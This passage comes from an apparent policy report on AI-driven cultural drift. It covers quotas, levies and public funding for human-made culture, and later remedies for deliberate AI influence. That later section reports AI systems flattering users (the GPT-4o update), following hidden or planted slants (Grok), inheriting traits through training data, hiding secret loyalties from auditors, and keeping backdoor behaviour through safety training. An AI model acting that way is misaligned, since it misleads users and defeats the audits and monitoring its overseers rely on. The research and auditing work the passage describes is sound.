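Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people in each of two groups, and detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400. A trial would have to start with more, because many people will drop out. Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, or 22% as many. At that rate, ending with 3,200 people would mean starting with about 14,500. Paying each of them $20, which The Decoder reports Piccardi and colleagues paid for ten days, would come to $290,000, and a six-month trial would probably have to pay more.

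Learning how creators respond requires changing the feed for whole communities, such as everyone who reads or writes in one genre or one small language. People in the same community resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (people per community − 1) × similarity within communities

With 1,000 people per community and a similarity of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 17,000 people, or 18 communities, in each group. That is too many for a browser-extension study but few for a streaming service or a fiction site. The Digital Services Act lets researchers request a platform's data but not change its ranking, so a funder who wants this trial would need to find a willing platform or persuade a regulator to make one run it.

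## Quotas, levies and public funding for human-made culture

A feed that ranked novels by what readers say they want would remove only part of the commercial pressure. AI makes stories, songs and pictures so cheaply that a carefully written novel would still have to compete with dozens that cost almost nothing to produce.

Governments have dealt with a similar imbalance since the 1920s, when Britain began requiring cinemas to show a minimum share of British films. An American series that has paid for itself at home can sell abroad for far less than a local drama costs to make, so broadcasters in small countries have a financial reason to import. Quotas reserve space for local work, levies help fund it, and public bodies commission it directly. These measures have a longer record than any other remedy for cultural drift, but they protect works by nationality and do not require that a person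 made them.

### What a 30% share of the catalogue achieves

Since 2018 the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required video-on-demand services, such as Netflix, to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to display those works prominently, for example in a home page section, through a search filter or in banners. Services with a small audience or turnover are exempt. The European Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024) explains that the share is based on the number of titles, with each film or season of a series counted as one. France sets these shares at 60% for European works and 40% for works in French, and can lower them for a service that promises to invest in new French work.

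Member states reported high compliance, with an average European share of 64% for 2021, but they gave figures for only 37% of the services covered, mostly small local ones. The share in independent samples was 36% in 2021 and 35% in 2023. Disney+'s European share in 2023 was 12% in Italy and Ireland.

The quota may have added little. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks the industry for the Council of Europe, found that catalogues had an average European share of 32% in September 2022, and its *US works dominate European VOD availability* gives the same figure for 2025. But shares vary widely. Of roughly 1,170 catalogues that Grece and Tran examined in February 2025 for *Promotion of European works*, about 530 had a European share of 30% or less. Some of those services are exempt, and regulators have seldom pursued the others. According to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission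 report on the promotion of European works*, only Czechia, Luxembourg and Romania reported acting against services that broke the looser rule in force from 2015 to 2019.

Putting a film in a catalogue doesn't guarantee that people will watch it. Colangelo (2026), in *Cultural Exception, Single Market Objectives and Regulatory Gaming*, cites data in which European works make up about 30% of catalogues but only 25% of viewing. But Grece and Tran find almost no gap between the two shares on subscription services in nine countries.

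| Origin | Share of films | Share of film viewing | Share of series seasons | Share of series viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All European works | 32% | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| From the viewer's own EU country | 7% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| From other EU countries | 16% | 11% | 10% | 6% |

Both findings can be right. Films make up 84% of titles, so the European share of the whole catalogue, about 31%, is close to the European share of films. If people spend three-quarters of their viewing time on series, European works get only 26% of viewing overall, even though they get their proportionate share within each format. The figures for individual countries matter more for policy. Viewers seek out work from their own country and watch less from the rest of the EU than the catalogue offers, which suggests that existing taste determines viewing more than the quota does.

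A quota for human-made work that counted titles would have a further problem. Every film made before the first AI generators would qualify, and old films are cheap, so a service could meet the quota without paying a living writer. In the 2023 sample, European works released since 2017 made up only 11.6% of titles. Portugal reserves half of its 30% quota for Portuguese-language works that independent producers made in the previous five years, and a human-made quota would need a similar condition.

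### Radio quotas and the stations that evaded them

French law has required radio stations since 1996 to devote at least 40% of their popular music to songs in French, with half of those from new talent or new releases. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, some stations played sixty French songs in a row early in the morning to reach their quota. The rules now count only songs that last at least two minutes or play in full, and that air between 6.30 a.m. and 10.30 p.m. on weekdays or 8 a.m. and 10.30 p.m. at weekends. In the 1970s, Canadian stations similarly grouped their quota songs in off-peak blocks known in the business as "beaver hours".

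Other stations met the French quota by repeating a few hits. Since 2016, if a station's ten most-played French songs take up more than half of its French airplay, the excess has not counted toward the quota. A streaming service under a human-made quota could use the same tricks, by putting human songs in playlists that nobody opens or by streaming one human star endlessly, so the quota would have to cover what people hear.

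France's definition of new talent is worth copying. The regulator keeps a list of confirmed artists, 757 of them in 2024, and treats every other French-language artist as new, according to the national music centre (CNM, 2025). Unknown musicians therefore benefit without registering, whereas a certificate for human-made work helps only those who apply.

Economists have doubted that radio quotas make music more varied. Richardson (2004), in *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II*, models stations as points along a line of listeners' tastes. Without a quota, the stations are already more alike than would be best for listeners, and a quota makes them even more alike. In a model of the whole record market, Richardson and Wilkie (2015), in *Faddists, Enthusiasts and Canadian Divas*, find that a quota makes domestic music more international in style. Perona (2010) also concludes that quotas reduce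 variety, in *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity*. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that broadcasters could fully comply with a rule about who makes music while the music grows more uniform. Similarly, people who all use the same chatbot could fill a quota for human-made work.

The evidence on whether quotas change what people listen to and watch is mixed. Ferreira and Waldfogel, in *Pop Internationalism* (2013), studied the pop charts of 22 countries from 1960 to 2007 and found a growing preference for domestic music, which airplay quotas might partly explain. South Korea halved its cinema quota in 2006, and Korean films' share of admissions fell from about 64% that year to 42% in 2008. From 2011 to 2019 their share was above half again, with the smaller quota still in force.

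Canada requires 35% of the popular music on commercial radio to be Canadian (Faguy, *The Future of Radio (Part IX)*). The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (2025) says Canadian music makes up about 10% of what people choose for themselves, and wants the quota cut to 25%. The association has an interest in a lower quota, but if its figure is right, half a century of quotas has left a large gap between what Canadians hear on the radio and what they choose. This doesn't prove the quotas failed, because Canadians make up about 11% of the combined population of Canada and the United States, and nobody knows what the share would have been without the quota. DIMA (2025), which represents streaming services, also argues against regulation, calling Canadian music "a story of growth, not crisis".

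### Levies and duties to invest

A levy pays creators for a use that nobody can track. Germany introduced one in 1965, when people began to copy music at home on tape recorders. Buyers pay a small charge on recorders or blank media, and in many countries now also on phones and hard drives. Collecting societies divide the money according to sales, broadcasts and surveys. France spends a quarter of the proceeds on new work, live performance and training for artists.

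Levies on copying equipment raise money reliably, but they mostly reward works that already sell. They also charge some people who copy nothing, and in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may not apply them indiscriminately to equipment bought for professional use.

EU countries can also require streaming services to invest in European works or pay into a national fund. Colangelo argues that governments have used this power mainly to help their own producers. Each country sets its own rate and conditions, so the European market stays fragmented, and producers still have reason to copy the most successful formats. He also cites a study by two French public bodies that found production costs had risen by almost 30%, at least partly because of the investment duties. If spending rose by half while costs rose by 30%, output would grow by only about 15%.

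Higher costs are a poor result if the aim is more French series, but they are less of an objection if the aim is to keep people making culture. Some of the 30% presumably went to writers, actors and crews, and better pay may persuade them to stay in the profession, which would be a partial success.

### Public broadcasting and direct support for artists

A public broadcaster can commission a drama that no advertiser would fund and put it in front of millions. It is hard to test whether this changes tastes, because public channels usually reached whole countries at once. The best evidence comes from commercial television. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels earlier or later in the 1980s. Towns with earlier access voted more for his party over several elections, and people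 who had watched as children did worse in reading and maths tests as adults. Market-selected entertainment can therefore have effects that last for decades, but the study doesn't show that a public channel would reverse them.

Ireland has tested paying artists directly in a randomised trial. From 2022 it gave €325 a week to 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and followed a control group. In the first year, recipients spent roughly half a day more each week on their art than the control group did. The government has since decided to make the scheme permanent. The evaluation measured artists' time, income and well-being, so it shows an effect on the supply of art but not on its audience. A funder could cheaply measure the audience too, by tracking how many people read, watch or hear each group's work.

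### Replacing "national" with "human-made"

Canada took a first step in November 2025, when its broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), changed its definition of a Canadian programme. Under CRTC (2025), a production earns points when Canadians fill key creative positions, such as director, screenwriter and lead performer. People, not AI, should fill these positions, though producers may still use AI as a tool. A production needs 60% of the points available to it, or 80% if Canadians own between 20% and 50% of the copyright. One group of broadcasters had argued that AI-generated material shouldn't affect a programme's status if the people using the tool were Canadian, and a weather channel had wanted its AI-assisted presenter to count.

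The rule still lacks detail. The CRTC admits that its consultation produced no clear path on AI, and McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) describes a principle but no detailed regime. The new criteria take effect only once the CRTC makes the necessary regulations.

Jobs are easier to check than prose because a regulator can look at contracts, credits and payrolls, whereas an AI detector relies on the finished work alone. But the percentage threshold could leave a loophole. Suppose a series has ten points available. Canadians hold positions worth five, foreigners hold positions worth three, and AI does the work of the other two. If the regulator counts the AI's positions as failures, the series scores 50% and fails. If it excludes them from the total, as it does with actors for a documentary that has none, the series scores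 five out of eight, or 62.5%, and passes.

A producer could get around a rule requiring human writers by hiring a screenwriter to approve a chatbot's script. Union agreements may limit this in film, but a novelist has no crew or payroll, so proof that a book is human-made would have to come from declarations, drafts and provenance labels. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make someone an author, but that copyright can protect a person's own selection, arrangement and changes. A funder of human-made fiction could apply this test to works that mix human and AI writing, but it would have to read drafts.

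A rule favouring human-made work is easier to defend under trade law than one favouring national work, since it treats a Brazilian novelist and a Canadian one alike. Nationality rules have needed special exemptions, and the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States lets a partner retaliate against them. However, most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so their governments could argue that a human-made rule discriminates in practice. Litigation is likely in any case. Apple, Amazon and Spotify are fighting a CRTC order that makes large streaming services pay into Canadian funds (The Canadian Press, 2025). Key parts of the scheme were still before the courts in February, according to Fasken's *Canadian Broadcasting Regulation in 2025 and Implications for the Year Ahead* (2026).

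Free-expression law limits quotas most in the United States. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, partly because a cable company controlled what could enter the home. In 2024 the Court's majority wrote that a platform's choice of which posts to show is protected expression. A law that forced an American bookshop or streaming service to promote human-made work would therefore be at risk of being struck down, while a grant to authors would be much safer. European law gives states more room to regulate broadcasters to protect pluralism.

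For now, a listening quota might change nothing on a service like Deezer, where human musicians already get at least 97% of streams. It would matter on services that promote AI tracks, or if the human share of streams fell.

### Claims on AI revenue

Most of the new money in 2025 and 2026 has come from licences and lawsuits. In September 2025 Stim, the Swedish songwriters' society, introduced a collective licence for AI companies that train on its members' music. A month later, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio and agreed to work with it on a new licensed service. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated books. That is a useful sum for a novelist, but it is a one-time payment for past copying and provides no continuing income for new work.

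Other proposals would take a regular share of AI companies' revenue. In December 2025, a committee of India's commerce ministry suggested giving AI companies an automatic right to train on published works and requiring them to pay a percentage of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. French senators proposed that year taxing AI companies' revenue in France if licensing talks failed.

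Neither plan would do much to reduce AI's price advantage. If an AI-written novel takes $20 of chatbot use, a 10% levy adds $2, while a human author needs thousands. So the effect depends almost entirely on how the money is spent. Suppose a levy raises €20 million a year. Shared equally among 100,000 writers, it comes to €200 each, too little to change anyone's plans. Grants of €50,000 would instead support 400 writers for a year.

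Sahoo wants a stronger duty, under which companies that deploy AI in creative fields must share licensing revenue to keep human cultural work economically viable. He doesn't say how much income counts as viable, or for how many people. A company might meet the duty by paying authors hardly anyone reads any more, which would protect their incomes while the culture drifted. Another part of his plan, a production index, could guard against this. The index is 1 minus the AI-made share of people's attention, averaged over fields such as books and music. If AI had 10% of attention in books, 2% in music and 6% in video, with equal weights, the index would be 0.94. A large enough fall within a year would trigger a review. A government could pass a quota now that takes effect only after such a fall, which would avoid burdening services where AI has barely any audience.

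Another approach is to fund public AI models. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in initial commitments, funds AI in the public interest, and Switzerland's Apertus is already available. A public chatbot doesn't need to hold its users' attention for advertisers, so its users are free of that part of commercial pressure. But a free and capable public model would make AI-written novels even cheaper, so for governments that want to support human authors, it addresses only the attention half of commercial pressure.

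### Incumbents, taste and state power

Public funding schemes usually choose recipients by formula or by committee. France taxes cinema tickets and returns much of the money to French producers in proportion to their past audiences, to spend on new films. The formula leaves officials little discretion but favours companies that are already successful. A committee can help newcomers, but what gets made then depends on the committee's taste, or a minister's. Ireland's lottery avoids both problems, since neither past sales nor an official's opinion affects the draw. It also involves no judgement of quality, which voters may accept for modest incomes but probably not for expensive films.

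The charge of paternalism applies more to quotas than to grants, because an airtime quota replaces a song that listeners might have preferred, while a grant adds a book to the shop. Colangelo doubts that the market threatens European culture at all, since viewers strongly prefer domestic work and streaming services increasingly supply it.

If readers who know how a novel was made still prefer the AI-written one, pushing them towards human authors would itself be a cultural change they wouldn't endorse. Answering this objection requires evidence about the audience. The labelling experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that at least some readers care about a text's origin. A stronger reply is that purchases have effects no single buyer considers. A reader may sensibly buy the cheap AI novel and also vote for grants to novelists, because she wants people to keep inventing stories that others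 can learn from. Grants that voters can end respect both choices, and labels let her change her mind.

The hardest objection to public funding is that it gives the state power over culture, as recent cases show. In July 2025 the US Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion already promised to public broadcasting, and the body that distributed the money has since closed. Sahoo concedes that organised interests could capture his citizens' assemblies too. Multi-year funding, boards that ministers can't dismiss and lotteries all reduce a government's control over what gets made, though a new majority can still repeal them. If taxes on AI companies paid for culture, the state would also come to depend on those companies' success, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that states funded by AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. These risks make small, separate funds safer than one large one, even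 if they cost more to run.

### Where the rules are open to change

Canada published two more policies in May 2026, one on making Canadian and Indigenous work easier to find online and one on spending. Neither imposes immediate obligations, according to Mondaq's *A Stream of New Policies*, so the details are still open to debate.

The EU's opportunity is more urgent because the Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and may propose changes (European Commission, 2025). The Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's media regulators, wants stronger promotion of European works and a law that covers content creators and podcasts. ACT (2025), which represents commercial broadcasters, argues that quotas require too much reporting and aren't the best way to support pluralism. The Society of Audiovisual Authors asks for a higher quota and compulsory prominence. None of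 its five priorities mentions AI, but one is to exclude certain types of programme from the quota, and that exclusion could cover AI-made works.

The directive's existing wording may already exclude AI-generated films from the quota. It defines European works as mainly made with "authors and workers" who live in Europe, and a film that AI generated from a few prompts has hardly any of either. The Commission could clarify in its guidelines on counting titles that such films don't qualify, without waiting for a new law. One lawyer could prepare a legal opinion and a short submission in a few weeks, and the response would show whether regulators are willing to use the quota to protect human authorship.

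## Remedies for deliberate cultural influence by AI systems

Grants and quotas can keep human authors in work, but they don't change what a chatbot tells people about those authors' books. If the chatbot's maker has trained it to speak well of large hotel chains, its summary of a novel will carry that slant to everyone who asks. Reducing this kind of influence means finding and removing the aim behind the slant, or limiting how much that aim can achieve.

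### Telling an aim from flattery

Training can give an AI system an aim that nobody planned. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. xAI said that when the model was asked what it thought, it had looked for its company's view to match it.

Developers can also deliberately give an AI system an aim. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the instructions of an earlier version of its chatbot Grok, which began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company called the change unauthorised. Alignment research could remove an unintended aim, but not one the developer wants.

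A flattering chatbot praises whatever each user already likes, so it might tell one user that ghost stories are the highest form of fiction and tell the next user the same about spy thrillers. Researchers could distinguish flattery from steering by giving the same system to people with opposite tastes. The system is steering them if both groups move towards the same books, and flattering them if each group becomes surer of what it already liked. Flattery usually comes from rewarding a model for users' approval, so its cause is close to commercial pressure, and changing the reward should reduce it.

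### How far AI can move people when told to persuade

Evidence about how much an AI system can influence people when instructed to (its capacity) is easily confused with evidence about whether it tries to without instruction (its tendency).

The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by giving information.

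| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

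The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more false claims.

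In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

The effects faded, though. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Ten conversations would move someone 19 points if each left 1.9 points and these added up, but they would do no more than one if repeating a case adds nothing. An experiment with repeated conversations could test whether the effects accumulate,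 which would be more informative about cultural drift than another contest with debaters.

The closest evidence on taste comes from a study of writing. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant suggested text favouring one side argued for that side more often, and their own opinions shifted towards it. An author who drafts with a slanted chatbot is in much the same position.

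### What systems do without being told

The best-known evidence of tendency concerns flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

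Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Checking the lists for anything related to owls didn't prevent the effect, which also occurred with harmful traits. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same starting model.

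If a publisher trained its own chatbot on text that a slanted model had written, the chatbot might inherit the slant even if none of that text mentioned hotels. Nobody has shown this for a slant that subtle, and the owl experiment shows how it could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Recording which model produced each batch of training data would be a better safeguard than reading the data.

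The evidence shows that training can produce flattery by accident, and the Grok cases show that political slants reach the public. None of it shows a model developing a lasting aim to change people's tastes.

### What the remedies measure, and who has adopted them

| Remedy | What it measures | Developers with a public commitment or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation tests before release | How often a model uses manipulative tactics, and how far people's views or actions move | Google DeepMind; signatories of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must assess the risk |
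| Audits for hidden aims | Whether investigators can find an aim that nobody has told them about | Anthropic, on its own models |
| Published instructions | Whether a model's behaviour matches rules that anyone can read | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Monitoring after release | How often real conversations show signs of influence | OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a study |
| Disclosure rules | Who paid for or chose a message | OpenAI says it labels adverts in ChatGPT and keeps them from affecting answers; Anthropic says Claude carries none |

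AI developers' commitments on persuasion and manipulation are uneven. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that its safety framework tracks and said it would address that risk through its usage rules instead. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, but Meta refused to sign it.

### Manipulation tests before release

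Google DeepMind has published the most detailed test, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It covers nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to one that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could commit to acting on their view, partly with real money.

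The model manipulated people when told to, and changed their beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Results also differed between countries and subjects, so passing the test on finance in Britain would be weak evidence about novels in India. Because the researchers gave both versions of the model their goal, the test can show how a model pursues a goal but not whether it already has one.

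The definition of manipulation also leaves a gap. Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation when it bypasses or undermines someone's ability to reason, and treat persuasion by evidence as mostly benign. Yet the AI systems that beat the debaters won mainly by making more claims. A summary of the hotel novel could be accurate in every sentence, include only details that make the sisters look stubborn, and still pass a test that counts manipulative tactics. The EU's AI Act is narrower still, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a shift in what people like to read would rarely meet that threshold.

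A cultural version of the test would be cheap. Participants could ask a chatbot what to read on holiday and then choose a free e-book. Half would use a chatbot with a hidden instruction to promote one publisher. If 20% of people would normally pick that publisher's books, about 770 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%. At £3 per person for a quarter of an hour and £10 per book, payments and books would cost about £20,000.

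### Audits for hidden aims

An audit looks for a model's aim without knowing in advance what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, including that system's invented preference for chocolate in recipes. Three of four teams then discovered what was wrong with the model by searching its training data, questioning it and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model, without access to its training data or internals.

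Outsiders usually have the same limited access as that fourth team. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models by sending them questions.

Later audits have been harder. AuditBench, a set of 56 models that researchers built in 2026, includes some with secret loyalties to a country and some that quietly oppose AI regulation. All of them deny it when asked. How easy they are to catch depends heavily on how the researchers trained them, so results on these practice models may overstate how well an auditor would do against a developer that is hiding something.

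A slant might also show only in certain conditions. If it appeared in one request in a thousand, an auditor would have to send about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to notice the odd answer. Finding the aim doesn't remove it, either. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to show harmful behaviors in response to a trigger phrase, and the behaviors survived standard safety training.

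Auditors can detect deliberate slant more easily if they guess what an AI's maker might want. They could ask a chatbot to summarise 400 stories twice, once with a large hotel chain as the buyer and once with a family firm, and have people rate how sympathetic each summary is to the sellers. A consistent difference would reveal a slant, whoever put it there. The test needs no access to the model's internals, but it would miss any interest the auditors hadn't thought of.

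### Publishing a model's instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and argument. These documents give outsiders a standard, without which a user who finds a slant couldn't show that the company had broken a promise.

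xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the South Africa episode. A reader comparing versions could now spot a similar change, provided the company published the prompt it was really using. But the published prompt for Grok 4 contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. That habit came from elsewhere in the system, and users found it by watching what the chatbot did. Publication works best against a late change by one employee and worst against anything that happened in training.

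### Monitoring after release

Only a developer can see most conversations with its chatbot, so it is best placed to measure influence in ordinary use. In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, most often because Claude confirmed what the user already believed. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. Approval ratings, which helped cause the GPT-4o episode, would therefore mislead a monitor.

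OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion requests a day at the time, so up to 250,000 answers a day could have shown such bias. An AI model graded the answers and could have missed any bias it shared.

In their studies, Anthropic assessed individual conversations and OpenAI assessed individual answers. This works for detecting flattery, but a cultural slant might look harmless in each conversation or answer and show only in the total. Developers could publish monthly counts of how often their chatbots recommend each publisher, language or country of origin, without releasing anyone's conversation. Researchers could compare these counts with library loans or sales. Publishing them would cost little, and rivals and journalists with a reason to look could see a sudden change.

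### Disclosure rules like those for political adverts

Since October 2025, EU law has required paid political adverts to name their sponsor and the election or issue they concern. Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political adverts in the EU. The rule cut paid political persuasion on their platforms, though not as its drafters intended, and campaigns can still reach people through ordinary posts.

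A similar rule for chatbots would require a company to say when someone has paid for a recommendation, or when it has trained the chatbot to favour a product or viewpoint. The rule may not protect readers much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-made doesn't make it less persuasive. People's views also shifted when Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned them that a writing assistant was biased.

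The stronger case for requiring disclosure is that a company that hides a paid slant would be breaking the law, and a former employee, a competitor or an auditor could expose it. This helps only with planted aims, since nobody can disclose an aim they don't know about.

### Making persuasion slower

The experiment with debaters also suggests a remedy that doesn't require knowing the aim of the influence. AI lost its advantage when its replies were shorter and slower. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, nobody knows which mattered, and few users would wait a minute and a half for an answer. Users would much more readily accept a limit on length alone, applied when they ask what to think of a book or a policy. This limit is worth testing, although a short answer can be slanted too.

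### Would aligned systems be enough?

Even if all these remedies worked and every AI system did what its developer wanted and approved of, Kulveit and colleagues hold that culture could still drift. The author's chatbot would help her finish the hotel novel, the agent's selector would find pitches that sell, and the bookshop's recommender would show customers what they tend to buy. Nobody in the chain would have a complaint about their AI, but the books could still grow more alike and more sensational. According to 80,000 Hours, people would go along with this because those who adopt AI first do well and their competitors copy them. Signs of trouble appear only later, when the systems turn out to have been pursuing stand-ins for success that don't quite match what is good for people.

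Honest advice might not break this pattern. If every publisher asked a truthful AI adviser, it might warn each of them that fiction was getting duller, but also that a publisher who gave up cheap AI novels while the others kept selling them would lose sales. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the same point about countries in an arms race, whose AI diplomats might still fail to agree even if they were clever and loyal. People also have to want the advice, because a system that respects its user's wishes won't tell her that her reading has narrowed if she doesn't want to hear it.

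Davidson argues the opposite in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In his view, people harmed by AI-made culture will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will do well, and others will copy them. Truthful assistants would warn leaders about disasters, and the leading states and AI companies are few enough to reach agreements. The process is slow, so society can study it as it happens and use much better AI to respond. He also expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research themselves, which would make lasting slight misalignment unlikely. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

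Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit uses the word to mean that a system does what its developer wants. He accepts that alignment would solve the problem if it meant acting on what humanity would want after careful reflection. No developer offers that, and it isn't clear how anyone would check that a system did this.

The withdrawn version of GPT-4o offers evidence for both sides. Users in the trial preferred the flattering model, which fits Kulveit's argument that a system can please people while serving them badly. After other users complained publicly, the company reversed itself within days, as Davidson's argument would predict. The correction was quick because anyone could see the flattery in a screenshot, which would not reveal a gradual loss of variety in novels.

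Davidson says that his reply on culture is not conclusive. To try to make the strongest case for the opposing view, he imagines sellers offering ever more subtly flattering and addictive AI while most customers stop wanting the truth. His estimate concerns the loss of all human control, but cultural drift can do a great deal of damage well short of that, for example to authors whose readers come to prefer chatbot prose while governments remain in charge.

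Kulveit's side has the better argument on cultural drift. Commercial pressure and convergent bias would continue even if models were perfectly obedient, so remedies for them are worth funding whatever happens in alignment. Davidson's case for waiting is sound for problems that better AI could later solve from scratch, but not for anything that has to be recorded now, such as the judgements of people who haven't yet read much chatbot prose.

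A trial could test whether honest advice changes what people choose, which is one point on which the two sides differ. Some users of a reading or music service would get a monthly note from an assistant on how varied their choices had been and how many were AI-made, with an offer to suggest something different. The others would get no note. After six months, researchers could compare what the groups chose and ask whether they were glad of their choices. They should also count how many people switched the notes off, because Davidson's argument depends on people continuing to listen to the advice.

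## Ranking the remedies: a worked estimate

A trial of honest advice would compete for money with selector audits, more varied chatbots and new recommender rankings. To choose between them, a funder has to put the four drivers on one scale, such as the share of all AI-driven cultural drift that one more full-time person would remove. The exact form of the marginal-value formula gives that share:

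drift removed = driver's share of all drift × share of the driver that a doubling of effort solves × log₂((people now + 1) ÷ people now)

### The inputs

Only the headcounts are based on actual counts, and most of those include guesses. Nobody has measured how much of the drift each driver causes, so those shares are assumptions. Commercial pressure gets the largest share, 45%, because it affects both how much AI-made work appears and what most platforms show. Convergent bias gets 25% because it affects everything people draft with a chatbot. Goal-directed influence gets 20% because a slant in one popular chatbot would reach a huge audience, though there is little evidence that such influence changes tastes. Machine preference gets 10% because language models so far choose between finished works in only a few parts of culture.

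The tractability figures are based on tests of the remedies where tests exist. The best fixes for machine preference remove about half of it in the laboratory, so doubling the field from four people to eight might get one of those fixes into a few real systems. Variety within one model is fairly easy to increase, but nobody has shown how to make rival companies' models differ from one another. Auditors with access to a model's internals have found planted aims, though nobody can make a developer remove an aim it wants the model to have. Re-ranking a feed changes what people see, but it often harms the platform's interests.

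The results are in parts per million (ppm) of all drift, so 1,600 ppm is 0.16%.

| Driver | Share of all drift | Share a doubling solves | People now | Calculation | Removed by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine preference | 3–30%, use 10% (assumed) | 2–12%, use 5% (estimated) | 1–13, use 4 (papers counted, time estimated) | 0.10 × 0.05 × log₂(5/4) | 1,600 ppm |
| Convergent bias | 12–50%, use 25% (assumed) | 1–4%, use 2% (estimated) | 5–200, use 30 (estimated) | 0.25 × 0.02 × log₂(31/30) | 240 ppm |
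| Goal-directed influence | 7–60%, use 20% (assumed) | 1–4%, use 2% (assumed) | 65–200, use 115 (staff counted, relevance estimated) | 0.20 × 0.02 × log₂(116/115) | 50 ppm |
| Commercial pressure | 25–80%, use 45% (assumed) | 0.3–3%, use 1% (assumed) | 70–400, use 170 (estimated) | 0.45 × 0.01 × log₂(171/170) | 38 ppm |

On these figures, one more person does about seven times as much good working on fixes for machine preference as on convergent bias, and about forty times as much as on commercial pressure. The product of the first two columns is between 0.4% and 0.5% for all four drivers, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how many people already work on each one.

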